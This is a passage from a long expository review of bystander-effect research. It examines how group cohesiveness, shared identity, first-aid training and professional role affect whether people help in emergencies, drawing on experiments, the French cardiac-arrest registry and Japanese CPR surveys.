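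The gap between 7 of 8 and 0 of 7 is too large to be chance, but part of the pattern does not fit the theory. A more salient norm should make strangers somewhat more helpful or leave them unchanged, yet none of them helped the weak man and two helped the healthy one. Rutkowski and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected and suggest that the Genovese murder also combined great need with low cohesiveness, but seven students are weak support for that comparison.

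An accident is more dangerous for a frail man, so the experiment changed the danger as well as the norm, and participants may have responded to the danger. The researchers checked only that other students thought the frail man needed more help (6.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 for the healthy man), and did not measure whether anyone was thinking about a duty to help. Every group had three members, so the second experiment provides no further evidence that cohesiveness changes the effect of group size.

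### Friends, companions and people who will meet again

Rutkowski and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment by Gottlieb and Carver in which group size had no significant effect on helping when participants expected to meet the other group members later. The proposed explanation is that people who will meet again can blame each other for doing nothing. But the victim was also a member of the group, so participants expected to meet the victim too, and this may have been why they helped.

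Horowitz (1971) found a reversal like the one in Chicago. Members of social-service groups, for whom helping was presumably a central norm, helped more when more people were present. The reversal was especially strong when the experiment strengthened members' identification with their group. People who join such groups may already be more helpful than average, which could explain why they help more overall. But that alone doesn't easily explain why they would help more when more people are present, so the result fits the argument about norms well.

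Pairs of friends seem to help more often than pairs of strangers, but friendship does not seem to reverse the bystander effect. In *A Lady in Distress* (1969), Latané and Rodin had participants overhear a woman fall and cry out in the next room. Help came from 70% of people who were alone, 40% of pairs of strangers and 70% of pairs of friends. Because a pair contains two potential helpers, 91% of pairs would have produced help if each person had acted independently at the lone rate. Friendship therefore weakened the bystander effect without removing it, which matches the finding by Fischer and colleagues that the effect is smaller when bystanders are not strangers.

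Companions may even reduce help with minor problems. *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers* (2020) reports a field experiment on dropped items in which 43% of people walking alone offered help, compared with 20% of those walking with someone else. Most of the companions were presumably friends or family. However, the experimenters could not choose who walked alone, and two people deep in conversation are less likely to notice a dropped item. In the same research, drivers with and without a passenger did not differ significantly in how often they stopped to let a pedestrian cross.

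A friend's presence might help a bystander more in a frightening emergency than when someone has dropped a glove, since picking up a glove takes no moral support. In interviews for *Factors influencing the performance of cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers* (2025), one person expected to be less scared with a friend nearby. Another saw no need to go over when so many people were already there. These are only people's own accounts of their motives, but they suggest why a friend and a crowd of strangers could affect the same person differently.

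### Bystanders who share a category

Strangers in a crowd often share a gender or nationality, or support the same football club. Self-categorisation theory implies that this can make them a group if the shared identity is salient. *The Responsive Bystander* (Levine and Crowther, 2008) reports four experiments on how such identities change the effect that the number of bystanders has on helping.

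In their first experiment, participants considered a scenario of street violence. Larger groups made them less willing to intervene if the other bystanders were strangers but more willing if they were friends. In the second experiment, when gender identity was salient, larger groups encouraged intervention if the bystanders and the victim were the same gender. The effect of group size also depended on the norms of the situation, some of which discouraged helping. Both experiments measured participants' intentions to intervene.

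In the third experiment, the other bystanders were physically present. Larger groups of women were more helpful to a female victim, but larger groups of men were not. Women became less likely to intervene as the number of men present increased, whereas men became more likely to intervene as the number of women increased. The same pattern appeared in the fourth experiment, the only one that Levine and Crowther say measured real-life helping.

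Sharing a category with the other bystanders does not fully explain the results for men. The victim was a woman, so she shared a gender with the female bystanders but was an outsider to a group of men. Having more men present did not increase helping, perhaps because the victim was not "one of us", or because the norms that men associate with being men did not call for help in that situation. The Chicago students helped an outsider more in larger groups, but their conversation had not drawn attention to any category that excluded him.

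Cohesiveness cannot explain why men helped more in front of more women, since the women were an out-group. A female audience plausibly reminds men that they are expected to protect women. People can also fear being judged for doing nothing, although evaluation apprehension is usually given as a reason for not helping.

In *The implicit identity effect*, Levine, Cassidy and Jentzsch (2010) found that larger groups could increase helping in line with the group's norms when the researchers first brought group membership to participants' minds. Women also reacted faster to words about communal life as the size of an imagined group grew, if they imagined the others as women rather than as strangers. This supports the idea that a larger in-group makes its norms more salient, although reacting faster to a word is very different from helping somebody.

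In another scenario study, *Situational Facilitators and Barriers of Bystander Intervention Intent in Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, Mainwaring, Scott and Gabbert asked 126 people how likely they would be to act if they saw somebody on a train trying to take an intimate picture of another passenger without consent. Their answers did not differ significantly whether the carriage had no other bystanders, bystanders who were friends with each other, or bystanders who were strangers.

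This is only weak evidence against Levine and Crowther. The friends in the carriage were friends with each other, not with the participant. The scenario also did not describe how the other passengers reacted, which Mainwaring and colleagues think may have weakened any effect. And the strangers did not reduce people's willingness to act, so there was no bystander effect for friendship to weaken.

### Arsenal supporters in a virtual bar

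*Bystander Affiliation Influences Intervention Behavior* (Rovira, Southern and colleagues, 2021) reports a virtual-reality experiment whose results point in the opposite direction to the reversal. The team reused the virtual bar in which Slater and colleagues had staged an attack on an Arsenal supporter. They recruited another 40 male Arsenal fans, and this time the victim always wore an Arsenal shirt. Three virtual men sat nearby, wearing either Arsenal shirts or plain ones. During the argument, one of them either urged people to do something or said that it was none of their business. Each combination of shirts and comments had ten participants.

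When the other bystanders were fellow Arsenal fans, 8 of 20 participants intervened in some way, compared with 17 of 20 when the bystanders wore plain shirts (p = 0.006). Rovira and colleagues suggest that people share responsibility only with those who seem equally obliged to act. When an Arsenal supporter is attacked, other Arsenal supporters ought to help him, so each can leave it to the rest. If the other bystanders have no connection with the club, the participant is the only one with a special duty to the victim.

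This explanation is appealing because it specifies which bystanders should matter, but the evidence for it is incomplete. If fellow fans had relieved participants of responsibility, one would expect the conditions to differ in how strongly participants reported feeling that they should stop the fight. Neither those answers nor the rest of the questionnaire differed noticeably between conditions. The question about stopping the fight seems to have measured something relevant, because people who reported that feeling more strongly intervened more often.

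Testing whether fellow fans reduced helping also requires a comparison with people who had no bystanders around them. For this, Rovira and colleagues used ten Arsenal fans who had gone through the same scene about two weeks earlier. These men intervened about as often as participants surrounded by people in plain shirts, and more often than those surrounded by Arsenal fans. But the latter difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two experiments. There is good evidence that fellow fans produced less intervention than outsiders did, but the paper's stronger conclusion, that the presence of fellow fans decreases helping, is less secure.

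The experiment provides little evidence about the power of norms. The spoken comments made no significant difference, but 19 of the 40 participants noticed no attempt to influence them. The virtual fans also never stepped in, whatever they said, so a participant who heard an Arsenal supporter say "we should do something" and then saw him do nothing received a mixed message about what the group expected.

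### Why the calm of similar people may be more persuasive

An older experiment found an even larger effect of similarity. Smith, Smythe and Lien (1972), in *Inhibition of helping behavior by a similar or dissimilar nonreactive fellow bystander*, had 60 male students witness a female experimenter in apparent physical distress. Of those who were alone, 65% helped. When a passive confederate was present, 35% helped if they believed his attitudes differed from theirs, and 5% helped if they believed his attitudes were similar.

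With 20 men in each condition, those percentages mean that 13, 7 and 1 of them helped. The difference between the similar and dissimilar companions is only just significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.04). The experiment is small, but it included men who were alone, so it can show how much each kind of companion reduced helping.

Smith and colleagues had predicted the result from Leon Festinger's theory of social comparison, which holds that people who cannot check an opinion against the facts compare it with the opinions of others, especially others like themselves. A bystander who is unsure whether a cry of pain is serious is in that position. If a man with the same values ignores the cry, he has presumably concluded that nothing is wrong, whereas a man with different values may simply be callous.

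To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a bystander thinks there is a 50% chance that a woman is hurt. He believes that somebody like him would look calm 10% of the time if she were hurt and 90% if she were not. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a person look calm should lower his estimate to 10%. If he believes that somebody unlike him would look calm 60% of the time if she were hurt and 90% if she were not, that person's calm should lower his estimate only to 40%.

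The bystander reasons correctly from a false assumption. Because of pluralistic ignorance, people like him will look calm in far more than 10% of real emergencies. Their similarity to him makes the problem worse because it makes their misleading calm seem more trustworthy.

Participants who failed to help beside the dissimilar confederate came to like him more and expected him to like them more. They may have felt closer to him because he had not helped either. If so, bystanders could begin to form a group because they had all failed to act, though the experiment did not test whether this affects what they do next.

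Similar people can also be more persuasive when they favour helping. Rovira and colleagues describe an experiment by Levine and colleagues (2002) in which participants watched camera footage of violence with two confederates, who either encouraged or discouraged intervention. The confederates influenced participants only if they appeared to belong to the participants' own group. The cohesiveness theory would predict this, since a group can influence its members either to help or not to help.

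The results of Smith and colleagues and of Rutkowski and colleagues are therefore easier to reconcile than they first appear. Rutkowski and colleagues' Chicago students sat in separate rooms and could not see anyone else remain calm. They had to rely on what they thought the others would do, and members of cohesive groups expected the others to help. Smith and colleagues' participants could see a like-minded man doing nothing. The bonds also differed, since the Chicago students had met and talked, while Smith and colleagues' participants had only been led to believe that a stranger shared their attitudes.

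Most real groups fall between these extremes, because their members can see each other but no experimenter has told them to stay passive. Latané and Rodin's pairs of friends, who were in that situation, helped more often than pairs of strangers but less often than two people acting independently would have. Friends may help more than strangers because they are better at noticing each other's alarm or less embarrassed to ask whether something is wrong.

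## Experiments on bystanders who know what to do

A nurse who hears somebody fall in the next room should have less need than most people to check how others are reacting. Skill might therefore reduce the bystander effect, but it could also raise helping in ways that don't make people less sensitive to the presence of others. Three well-known psychology experiments in the 1980s produced conflicting results. Two suggest that competent people resist the influence of other bystanders. In the third, first-aid training made help much better but no more frequent.

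### Four ways in which skill could matter

Training can help a person recognise an emergency. In *Initial bystander response to a simulated out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024), 16 laypeople wearing eye-trackers came across a staged collapse. Five noticed the casualty within 40 seconds and helped at once, while two noticed but never helped. In interviews afterwards, participants attributed their delays partly to not recognising a cardiac arrest or misreading what was happening.

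Learning to recognize emergencies should weaken pluralistic ignorance, because someone who knows what a cardiac arrest looks like relies less on other people's reactions. In the earlier invented example, a like-minded companion's calm lowered a bystander's estimate of the chance that a woman was hurt from 50% to 10%. If training had made him 95% sure at the start, the same calm would have lowered it only to 68%. Training can also discourage people from helping, since it may teach them that most falls are harmless.

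Skill can also make people confident that their help will work. According to Noba's *Helping and Prosocial Behavior*, an online textbook chapter, people who believe their help is effective are more likely to help in future. Krieger, Serrano and Neighbors (2017) surveyed students about emergencies involving alcohol. HECAOD's *Self-efficacy linked to college students' likelihood to intervene in alcohol-related emergencies*, a summary by a prevention centre at Ohio State University, reports that students who had intervened before were more confident in their ability to do so, and that this confidence partly accounted for the link between past and future intervening. The survey cannot show that confidence causes helping, because helping successfully could also make students confident.

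Doubt about one's own ability is not one of the three bystander processes. A person alone with a choking man can feel it as strongly as a person in a crowd, so removing it should mainly raise helping in both situations. The presence of others makes this doubt a stronger deterrent only if the doubter thinks that somebody else there would do a better job. In that case, confidence weakens diffusion of responsibility by removing a reason to leave the job to others.

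A third possibility is that skilled people feel less evaluation apprehension, the worry about being judged. A nurse who kneels beside a stranger is unlikely to look foolish, even if the stranger turns out to be fine. But skilled people may also have more to lose, because onlookers will expect them to get it right. The textbook *Social Psychology: Core Concepts and Emerging Trends* points out that people who know how to help may still hold back for fear of embarrassment, injury or a lawsuit.

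Finally, people with the right skill may feel that the task is theirs, which would directly weaken diffusion of responsibility. Noba gives the example of race officials at the 2013 Boston Marathon, who rushed to the victims after two bombs exploded near the finish line, despite the many spectators. Noba plausibly attributes this to their official role, but does not compare the share of officials who helped with the share of spectators who did. A role is also different from a skill, since a race official may feel obliged to act without knowing how to treat a wound.

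Hewstone, Stroebe and Jonas's *An Introduction to Social Psychology* (2016) cites the psychologist Hans-Werner Bierhoff for the view that feeling responsible predicts helping better than feeling competent does, although competence can contribute to the feeling of responsibility. If so, training may achieve more by making people feel responsible for helping than by making them feel able to help.

### How more responsibility can look like immunity

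Latané proposed in 1976 that a person's sense of responsibility depends on the force of the situation divided by some power of the number of people present. Staub's *Positive Social Behavior and Morality* (1978) describes the idea, which in symbols is

*R* = *S* ÷ *N*^*t*

where *R* is the responsibility a person feels, *S* is the force of the situation, *N* is the number of people present, including that person, and *t* sets how quickly responsibility falls as the group grows.

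Suppose *t* is 0.5 and people act whenever *R* is above 1. Let *S* be 3 for a nurse, who feels strongly that dealing with injuries is her responsibility, and 1.2 for an untrained student. Both act when they are alone. With one companion, *N* is 2, so both values are divided by about 1.4. The nurse's responsibility falls to 2.1 and she still acts, while the student's falls to 0.85 and he does not. Company has reduced both by the same proportion, but the nurse's stays above 1 because it was higher to begin with. Anyone who saw only whether they acted would wrongly conclude that nurses are immune to the bystander effect.

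With fifteen companions, *N* is 16 and the nurse's responsibility falls to 0.75, so she does nothing either. True immunity would require a lower *t*, meaning that the presence of others mattered less to her. An experiment with a single companion cannot distinguish these possibilities, though they lead to very different predictions about large groups. Staub suggests that conditions which discourage helping have less influence once something has focused responsibility on a particular person, which is closer to true immunity.

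### Nurses and a man on a ladder

Writers who say that nurses resist the bystander effect usually rely on Cramer, McMaster, Bartell and Dragna (1988), *Subject Competence and Minimization of the Bystander Effect*. According to the account in Hogg and Vaughan's textbook *Social Psychology*, the participants were students, some of them registered nurses and the rest taking general courses. Each waited with a confederate who did nothing to help. A workman the participant had seen earlier then seemed to fall off a ladder in the next corridor, and the participant heard recorded moans. The nurses were more likely than the other students to go to him. In a questionnaire afterwards, the nurses said they felt able to help because of their skills.

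This comparison alone cannot show whether competent people help more in general or are less affected by a passive bystander. Psychologists usually cite the experiment for the stronger claim that the passive confederate reduced helping among the general students but not among the nurses. That claim requires comparing each group with similar people who waited alone.

The conclusion that company doesn't affect nurses also depends on finding no difference between nurses who were alone and nurses who had company, which is persuasive only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. Suppose that company lowered nurses' helping from 80% to 60%. With 20 nurses in each condition, a standard test would miss this drop about seven times in ten. A small experiment can therefore show convincingly that company affects nurses less than other students, if the difference is very large, but it can't show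 that company has no effect on nurses.

The passive confederate made the test demanding in one respect, because Fischer and colleagues found a stronger bystander effect with such confederates than with real participants. But having only one companion left the participant with much of the responsibility. The accident also suited people with medical training. Participants could not see the workman and had to judge how badly he was hurt from a noise and some moaning, and nurses had experience of hearing people in pain.

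The experiment therefore does not show which of the four routes mattered. The nurses' answers suggest it was confidence, but they answered after the emergency, when anyone who had just helped would probably claim to have known how. Nurses also differ from other students in ways besides skill. They may be older, they have chosen a job that consists largely of helping people, and their profession expects them to respond to injuries.

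### Competence from a few films

Pantin and Carver (1982), in *Induced Competence and the Bystander Effect*, avoided much of this problem by creating the competence themselves. According to Hogg and Vaughan, Pantin and Carver showed students a series of films about first aid and emergencies. Three weeks later, the students had a chance to help a confederate who appeared to be choking. The bystander effect was smaller among students who had seen the films.

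Experiments that randomly assign some people to learn first aid give better evidence that competence affects helping than comparisons between nurses and other people do. People who become nurses might already be unusually calm in a crisis, and so would resist the influence of a passive bystander even if their training had taught them nothing relevant. Random assignment makes calm people as likely to end up in one group as in the other, so any later difference in helping beyond what chance would produce must come from what the experimenters did.

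A film about emergencies shows what choking looks like and what to do about it, and it may also suggest that ordinary people are supposed to step in. The experiment shows that the film as a whole made a difference, but it doesn't show that knowledge of technique did. The three-week delay makes it less likely that the students merely had emergencies on their minds, though some may still have connected the films with a person choking in front of them.

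The students had no professional role and can't have gained much practical skill from watching films. If the result is right, people do not need to be experts to resist the influence of other bystanders. It may be enough to have some idea of what is wrong and what to try. That makes the next result harder to explain, because its participants had far more training.

### Red Cross training and arterial bleeding

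Shotland and Heinold (1985), in *Bystander Response to Arterial Bleeding*, staged an accident in which the victim seemed to be bleeding from an artery. They compared students with and without American Red Cross first-aid training, and also varied the number of bystanders and how ambiguous the situation was. The experiment could therefore separate the effect of training on helping in general from its effect on how much other bystanders influenced people.

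Trained students were no more likely to help than untrained ones, and students still helped less when other bystanders were present. But when they did help, trained students gave much better help than untrained ones.

Better help can save lives even if no more people give it. In simple terms,

chance of survival = chance that someone helps × chance that the help works

Suppose that somebody helps in 75% of incidents, whether or not the bystanders have had training. If training raised the chance that the help works from 40% to 80%, the victim's chance of survival would double from 30% to 60%. A large gain is plausible because an arterial wound can kill within minutes, and a bystander who knows to press on it may save a victim who would die if the helper didn't know what to do.

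How researchers count help also matters. A bystander can help directly, by stopping the bleeding, or indirectly, by fetching somebody or calling an ambulance, which anyone can do. If both count equally, an untrained student who runs for help looks as helpful as a trained one who applies pressure to the wound, and the overall rate of helping leaves out most of what training achieved. Latané and Darley's account of helping as a series of steps allows for this difference, since a person who has accepted responsibility still has to choose what to do.

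Pantin and Carver gave participants the skill themselves, whereas Shotland and Heinold studied students who had taken a first-aid course, which students normally choose to do. Such students are probably more interested in helping than average, which should have made training look more effective than it was. Yet they helped no more often than others, and their likely interest in helping makes this stronger evidence against a large effect of training on willingness to help.

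The finding that bystanders still reduced helping is less decisive about whether training gives any protection from their influence. An average over trained and untrained students can show a clear bystander effect even if training partly protects people from it. Suppose the presence of others reduced helping by 40 percentage points among untrained students and by 20 among trained students. The average drop would be 30 points, even though the effect on trained students was half as large. The result does contradict the idea that anyone who learns first aid stops being affected by the people around them.

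### Teaching first-aid students about the bystander effect

If first-aid courses teach technique but do not make people more willing to use it, one remedy might be to teach students why bystanders hesitate. Hawks, Peck and Vail-Smith tested this with university first-aid students in *An Educational Test of Health Behavior Models in Relation to Emergency Helping* (1992). One group received an extra unit on what stops bystanders from helping, which combined information with several techniques for changing behaviour, while the other group did not. The researchers then put the students through a simulated emergency.

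Of the 43 students who had taken the extra unit, 14 (32.6%) responded appropriately, compared with 3 of the 41 others (7.3%). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large (p = 0.004). But with so few students, the size of the improvement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 41 percentage points.

The low figure for ordinary first-aid students is at least as interesting as the improvement. More than nine in ten of them did not respond appropriately to an apparent emergency, even though they were learning how to. Some of them may have helped, but in the wrong way or too late. Among students who took the extra unit, about two thirds still failed to respond appropriately.

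Both groups were learning first aid, so first-aid training cannot explain the difference between them. The unit must have changed something else, perhaps the students' fear of embarrassment or their sense that they had to act themselves. This fits the view that a course can teach skill or responsibility, either one without the other. The experiment did not compare students who were alone with students in company, so it shows that the unit raised helping, but not that it made students less affected by the presence of other people.

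Hawks and colleagues found the benefit mainly among women (p = 0.001). This result deserves some caution because only 17 students in the whole experiment responded appropriately, and dividing them by sex and group leaves very few in each category. A significant improvement among women but not men also would not by itself show that the unit worked better for women. That would require a direct test of the difference between the sexes.

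Learning about bystanders may also make people without special skills more likely to help. In a 1978 experiment by Beaman and colleagues, some students learned about the psychology of helping, including why people fail to act, but not how to treat an injury. Others attended a lecture that did not mention helping or received no teaching. According to the teaching site InThinking, the students then took a questionnaire on the material, and two weeks later came to what they thought was an unrelated study of communication. The students who had learned about helping were more likely to help in the emergency that followed.

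In a later trial, *Can training improve laypersons' helping behaviour in first aid?*, Van de Velde and colleagues (2013) expanded an ordinary first-aid course with a lesson on the barriers to helping, then staged a heart attack without warning. The lesson affected neither how quickly people sought help nor what they did. They measured speed and particular actions, whereas Hawks and colleagues judged whether the whole response was appropriate, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a lesson on bystanders can work, but not reliably.

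### Why the experiments disagree

The amount of training does not explain the pattern well. Registered nurses had the most training and, as one would expect, resisted the influence of a passive bystander. But Pantin and Carver's students, who had only watched films, also seem to have resisted it. Red Cross training, however, did not make Shotland and Heinold's students more likely to help.

Whyte, Ward and colleagues (2012), in *Nurses' immediate response to the fall of a hospitalized patient*, found that experienced nurses were more likely than novices to take the right steps in the right order. The novices assessed the situation superficially and then failed to react properly. Responding to a patient's fall was part of the job for both groups, so they probably differed in knowledge rather than responsibility. The findings suggest that a nursing qualification does not guarantee competence,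 but they are consistent with Shotland and Heinold's finding that training affects the quality of help. They do not show whether the presence of others affects experienced nurses less.

The clarity of the emergency explains more. Training can help somebody recognise an emergency only if other people might miss it. A thud and some moans in a corridor could mean a broken back or a bruise, so a nurse's judgement is valuable. Heavy bleeding frightens everybody, so a trained student has little advantage in recognising the emergency. Shotland and Heinold varied the ambiguity of the accident, but even their more ambiguous version may have been clearer than an unseen fall.

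An experiment by Fischer, Greitemeyer, Pollozek and Frey (2005) shows how much the situation can affect helping, even when bystanders are given no training. Participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50% of those who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone posing as another participant. When he was large and powerful, the figures were 44% and 40%, according to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. The greater danger almost removed the influence of the other person, but it did not make people who were alone more helpful.

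One explanation is that a large, violent man left no doubt that the woman was in trouble, so participants did not need to look to their companion for clues. If a clear emergency can make ordinary people indifferent to a passive companion, skill can do little to reduce the companion's influence further. Skill should therefore have the greatest effect on sensitivity to others when an emergency is hard for laypeople to recognise but easy for experts. Nobody seems to have tested this by giving trained and untrained people, alone and in company, the same accident in a clear and an unclear form, with enough participants to compare all eight groups. Another possible explanation of the result is that a companion may be more welcome when the attacker is dangerous, because the participant might need help.

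Professional role probably matters too. Registered nurses are expected to look after injured people, and may feel this duty even as students waiting in a corridor. People with a Red Cross certificate have a skill but no such role, and may still regard emergencies as a job for professionals. This would explain why nurses helped more than other students while certificate holders did not. It doesn't explain Pantin and Carver's result, because watching films doesn't give participants a professional role. A sense of professional duty may also depend on who else is present, and the nurse's companion gave no sign of being a nurse.

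The experiments may also disagree because they had too few participants. A test for moderation subtracts the drop in helping among skilled people from the drop among unskilled people. With equal groups, the margin of error for this result is twice as wide as the margin for the overall difference between skilled and unskilled people. Precision improves only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a difference of the same size takes four times as many participants.

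With typical rates of helping, an experiment needs about 175 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in how often skilled and unskilled people help. It needs about 700 to have the same chance of detecting that the presence of other bystanders reduces helping by 20 points less among skilled people than among unskilled people. Staging emergencies takes a lot of work, often with one participant at a time, and few experiments have close to 700 participants. An experiment with 175 could detect that skill eliminated a 40-point bystander effect, but it would usually fail to detect that skill halved the effect.

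Small experiments that find a striking result are also more likely to be published, and they tend to exaggerate it. The evidence that competence makes people less sensitive to other bystanders is therefore weaker than the claim's place in textbooks suggests. The three experiments are most consistent with competence partly protecting people from this influence, most strongly when expertise helps them see that something is wrong.

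## Trained people in real emergencies

Staged emergencies test a few people at a time, but ambulance services attend thousands of real emergencies every year. Cardiac arrests are useful for studying trained bystanders because survival depends heavily on how soon someone starts cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), pressing repeatedly on the patient's chest, sometimes with breaths in between. In France, emergency doctors also record who the bystander was and whether they started CPR.

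### The French cardiac-arrest registry

*The association between the type of bystander and survival* (Benkerrou, Lockhart and colleagues, 2025) analysed 89,861 cardiac arrests outside hospital between July 2011 and April 2023, all with a medical cause and at least one bystander. The researchers classified the first person who saw the collapse or found the patient and was not part of the emergency response. Health professionals and professional first responders, such as firefighters, counted as bystanders only if they were off duty.

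| First bystander | Cases | Witnessed collapses | Started CPR | Adjusted odds of starting CPR (family = 1) | Patients alive after 30 days with good brain function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 62,210 | 67.9% | 43.9% | 1 | 2.4% |
| Other layperson | 12,050 | 64.4% | 56.5% | 1.10 | 8.0% |
| Off-duty health professional | 12,516 | 77.8% | 80.9% | 6.38 | 4.6% |
| Off-duty first responder | 3,085 | 86.1% | 90.5% | 14.75 | 10.2% |

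The two trained groups together started CPR in 82.8% of cases, and laypeople in 46.0%. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and medical history, the location and several other factors, trained bystanders had 7.38 times the odds of starting CPR that laypeople had (95% confidence interval 6.96 to 7.84). If a layperson has a 46% chance of starting CPR, this odds ratio implies a chance of about 86% for a trained person, a little under twice as high.

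This large gap contrasts with the arterial-bleeding experiment, in which trained students helped no more often than untrained ones. Much of the gap probably arises because the researchers counted CPR rather than help of any kind. The emergency services managed every case in the registry, so somebody must have called them, but a layperson who phoned for an ambulance and waited beside the patient counts as not having started CPR. The figures are good evidence that trained people give skilled help more often, but weaker evidence that they are more willing to help at all.

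The registry may also miss trained people who did nothing. An off-duty nurse who helps the patient will probably tell the ambulance crew that she is a nurse. If she stays at the back of a crowd, nobody will know, and the form will record someone else as the bystander. These omissions would exaggerate the difference between trained bystanders and laypeople, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Trained bystanders started CPR in 12,912 of the recorded cases. Their rate would fall to the laypeople's 46% only if about 12,500 other trained people had stood by unrecorded, almost one for each who acted.

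The adjustment has two weaknesses. First, it leaves out whether anyone saw the collapse. Someone did in 79.5% of cases where the bystander had medical training, compared with 67.4% where the bystander was a layperson, and a person who finds someone already lifeless may reasonably think it is too late. Second, it includes the time the patient went without CPR. A bystander who starts CPR ends that period, so the model partly holds constant the outcome it is meant to explain. The unadjusted odds ratio for training is 5.65, so the main conclusion does not depend on the adjustment, but the adjusted ratio of 7.38 is not a precise estimate of training's effect.

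As in the nurse experiment, the trained people had chosen caring jobs, so training may not explain the whole difference. Some of the arrests happened in healthcare facilities, where an off-duty professional may have equipment close by and feel almost as responsible as at work. Benkerrou and colleagues adjusted for location but give no separate figures for trained people who came across a stranger in the street. The survival figures suggest that many of the health professionals' patients were frail. Although the professionals started CPR far more often, 4.6% of their patients survived with good brain function, compared with 8.0% of other laypeople's patients. After adjustment, this kind of survival was more likely among the professionals' patients.

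Patients treated by a trained bystander had 1.69 times the adjusted odds of surviving with good brain function compared with those treated by laypeople. The model adjusts for time without CPR, so an earlier start is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Trained people may also have given better CPR, but the registry does not record its quality.

### Why relatives did no better than strangers

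Family members were the first bystanders in 69.2% of cases, and they started CPR less often than any other group. Most of the gap between them and other laypeople disappeared after adjustment, since an odds ratio of 1.10 would raise a family member's 44% chance of starting CPR to only 46%. Among people without medical training, family members were therefore no more likely than others to start CPR, with or without the adjustment.

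Benkerrou and colleagues also found that the adjusted odds of starting CPR were 2.79 times as high for non-family bystanders as for family members. That figure makes families look worse than they were, because more than half of the non-family bystanders were off-duty professionals. The comparison is also a little less clear because some people fit two categories, such as a patient's daughter who is a nurse.

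Closeness to the victim had far less effect on whether people started CPR than it had in the Copenhagen street fights, or than a shared football club had in the shirt experiments. A stranger can walk away from a fight or a twisted ankle without much guilt. Most people already care about a husband who has collapsed in the kitchen, so something other than indifference must have stopped most of the relatives who did not start CPR.

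The relatives' age was probably one difficulty, since chest compressions are hard physical work and the median patient was 71, so many relatives were presumably elderly partners. Benkerrou and colleagues did not analyse the bystander's age, but adjusting for the patient's age partly makes up for this because spouses tend to be of similar age.

Being alone at home can also make it harder to help. When a relative was the first bystander, 94.2% of the cardiac arrests happened at home, compared with 40.0% for everyone else. A person alone in a house has to recognise the arrest, phone for help and perhaps drag the patient onto the floor, with nobody to take over if they tire. According to the theory of diffusion of responsibility, having nobody to share the responsibility with should make people more likely to act. The registry analysis does not show how many relatives were alone, but if many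 were, sole responsibility was often not enough to make them act.

Benkerrou and colleagues suggest that shock, fear and disbelief can keep relatives from recognising how serious the situation is. This is plausible, but most of the gap between relatives and other laypeople disappears after adjustment, which leaves little for shock to explain. Shock could still matter if relatives' greater concern for the patient offsets its effect.

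Relatives became more likely to start CPR during the study period, and the highest and lowest yearly rates were 25.4 percentage points apart. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that emergency call handlers increasingly talked callers through CPR by phone. If so, many relatives had held back because they didn't know what to do, and a stranger's instructions could make up for some of their lack of training. Their patients' survival with good brain function did not rise significantly, perhaps because the CPR still came too late or was done poorly.

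### Trained people in a crowd

Benkerrou and colleagues did not examine how many other people were present, so their study cannot show whether company affects trained people less.

Kono, Takaishi and colleagues (2024), in *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest*, asked 1,088 people in Japan what they would do if someone had a cardiac arrest at a railway station, either on a quiet weekday afternoon or in the rush hour. On the quiet platform, 84.2% were willing to run up and call for help, compared with 70.5% on the crowded one. Willingness to fetch an automated external defibrillator (AED), a portable device that can restart a normal heart rhythm with an electric shock, fell from 49.4% to 42.8%. Willingness to use one fell from 30.7% to 27.9%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

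A third of the respondents had taken a course in using an AED. The crowd made both trained and untrained respondents significantly less willing to call for help and to fetch the device. It made only the trained respondents less willing to use the device, perhaps because few untrained respondents would have used one even on an empty platform. Kono and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that training changes the bystander effect.

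However, the researchers tested the two groups separately, so training could have reduced the crowd's influence without removing it. More than half of the trained respondents had taken their last course at least five years earlier. The survey is still evidence against the idea that a course removes the crowd's influence, at least on how people expect themselves to act. The researchers excluded doctors, so the survey doesn't show whether professionals are different.

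### What makes professionals hesitate

*Attitudes and Behaviors Toward Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Among Healthcare and Non-healthcare Workers* (2024) provides some evidence that being watched deters skilled people more than others. In December 2019, Matsumoto, Tsugihashi and colleagues surveyed doctors, nurses, care workers and members of the public in Japan, 412 of each. Respondents rated their resuscitation skills, their worries about performing CPR, and how likely they would be to take various steps if someone collapsed in front of them.

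In all four groups, people who rated their skills more highly were more likely to say they would act. People who worried about being watched (evaluation apprehension) were less likely to say they would call out to a stranger who had collapsed. The correlations, converted from the published results, are −0.32 for nurses, −0.21 for doctors, −0.13 for care workers and −0.11 for the public. The difference between nurses and the public is too large to be due to chance. Evaluation apprehension therefore seems to matter more among professionals, or at least among nurses.

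Members of the public and care workers who worried that their technique might be wrong were more likely to say they would call an ambulance (r = 0.20 for the public), while doctors and nurses with the same worry were less likely to say so (r = −0.18 and −0.12). Laypeople who doubt their ability can call someone more skilled. Doctors may feel that they are supposed to be that person, but this is only a guess, and it is odd that such a doubt would discourage a phone call.

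Medical knowledge can also make the risks more vivid. Doctors and nurses who worried about contamination from blood were less willing to give a stranger mouth-to-mouth resuscitation (r = −0.23 and −0.20), but the public showed no such relationship. With a relative or close acquaintance, the link was weaker for doctors and almost disappeared for nurses.

These correlations do not show that doctors and nurses are less willing to help than other people. Matsumoto and colleagues do not report the average willingness of each group, and a nurse who worries about being watched may be less skilled than her colleagues. They do cite a 2019 survey in Taiwan by Huang and colleagues in which healthcare staff were less willing than others to perform CPR as bystanders. The French registry, which recorded what people actually did, would suggest the opposite.

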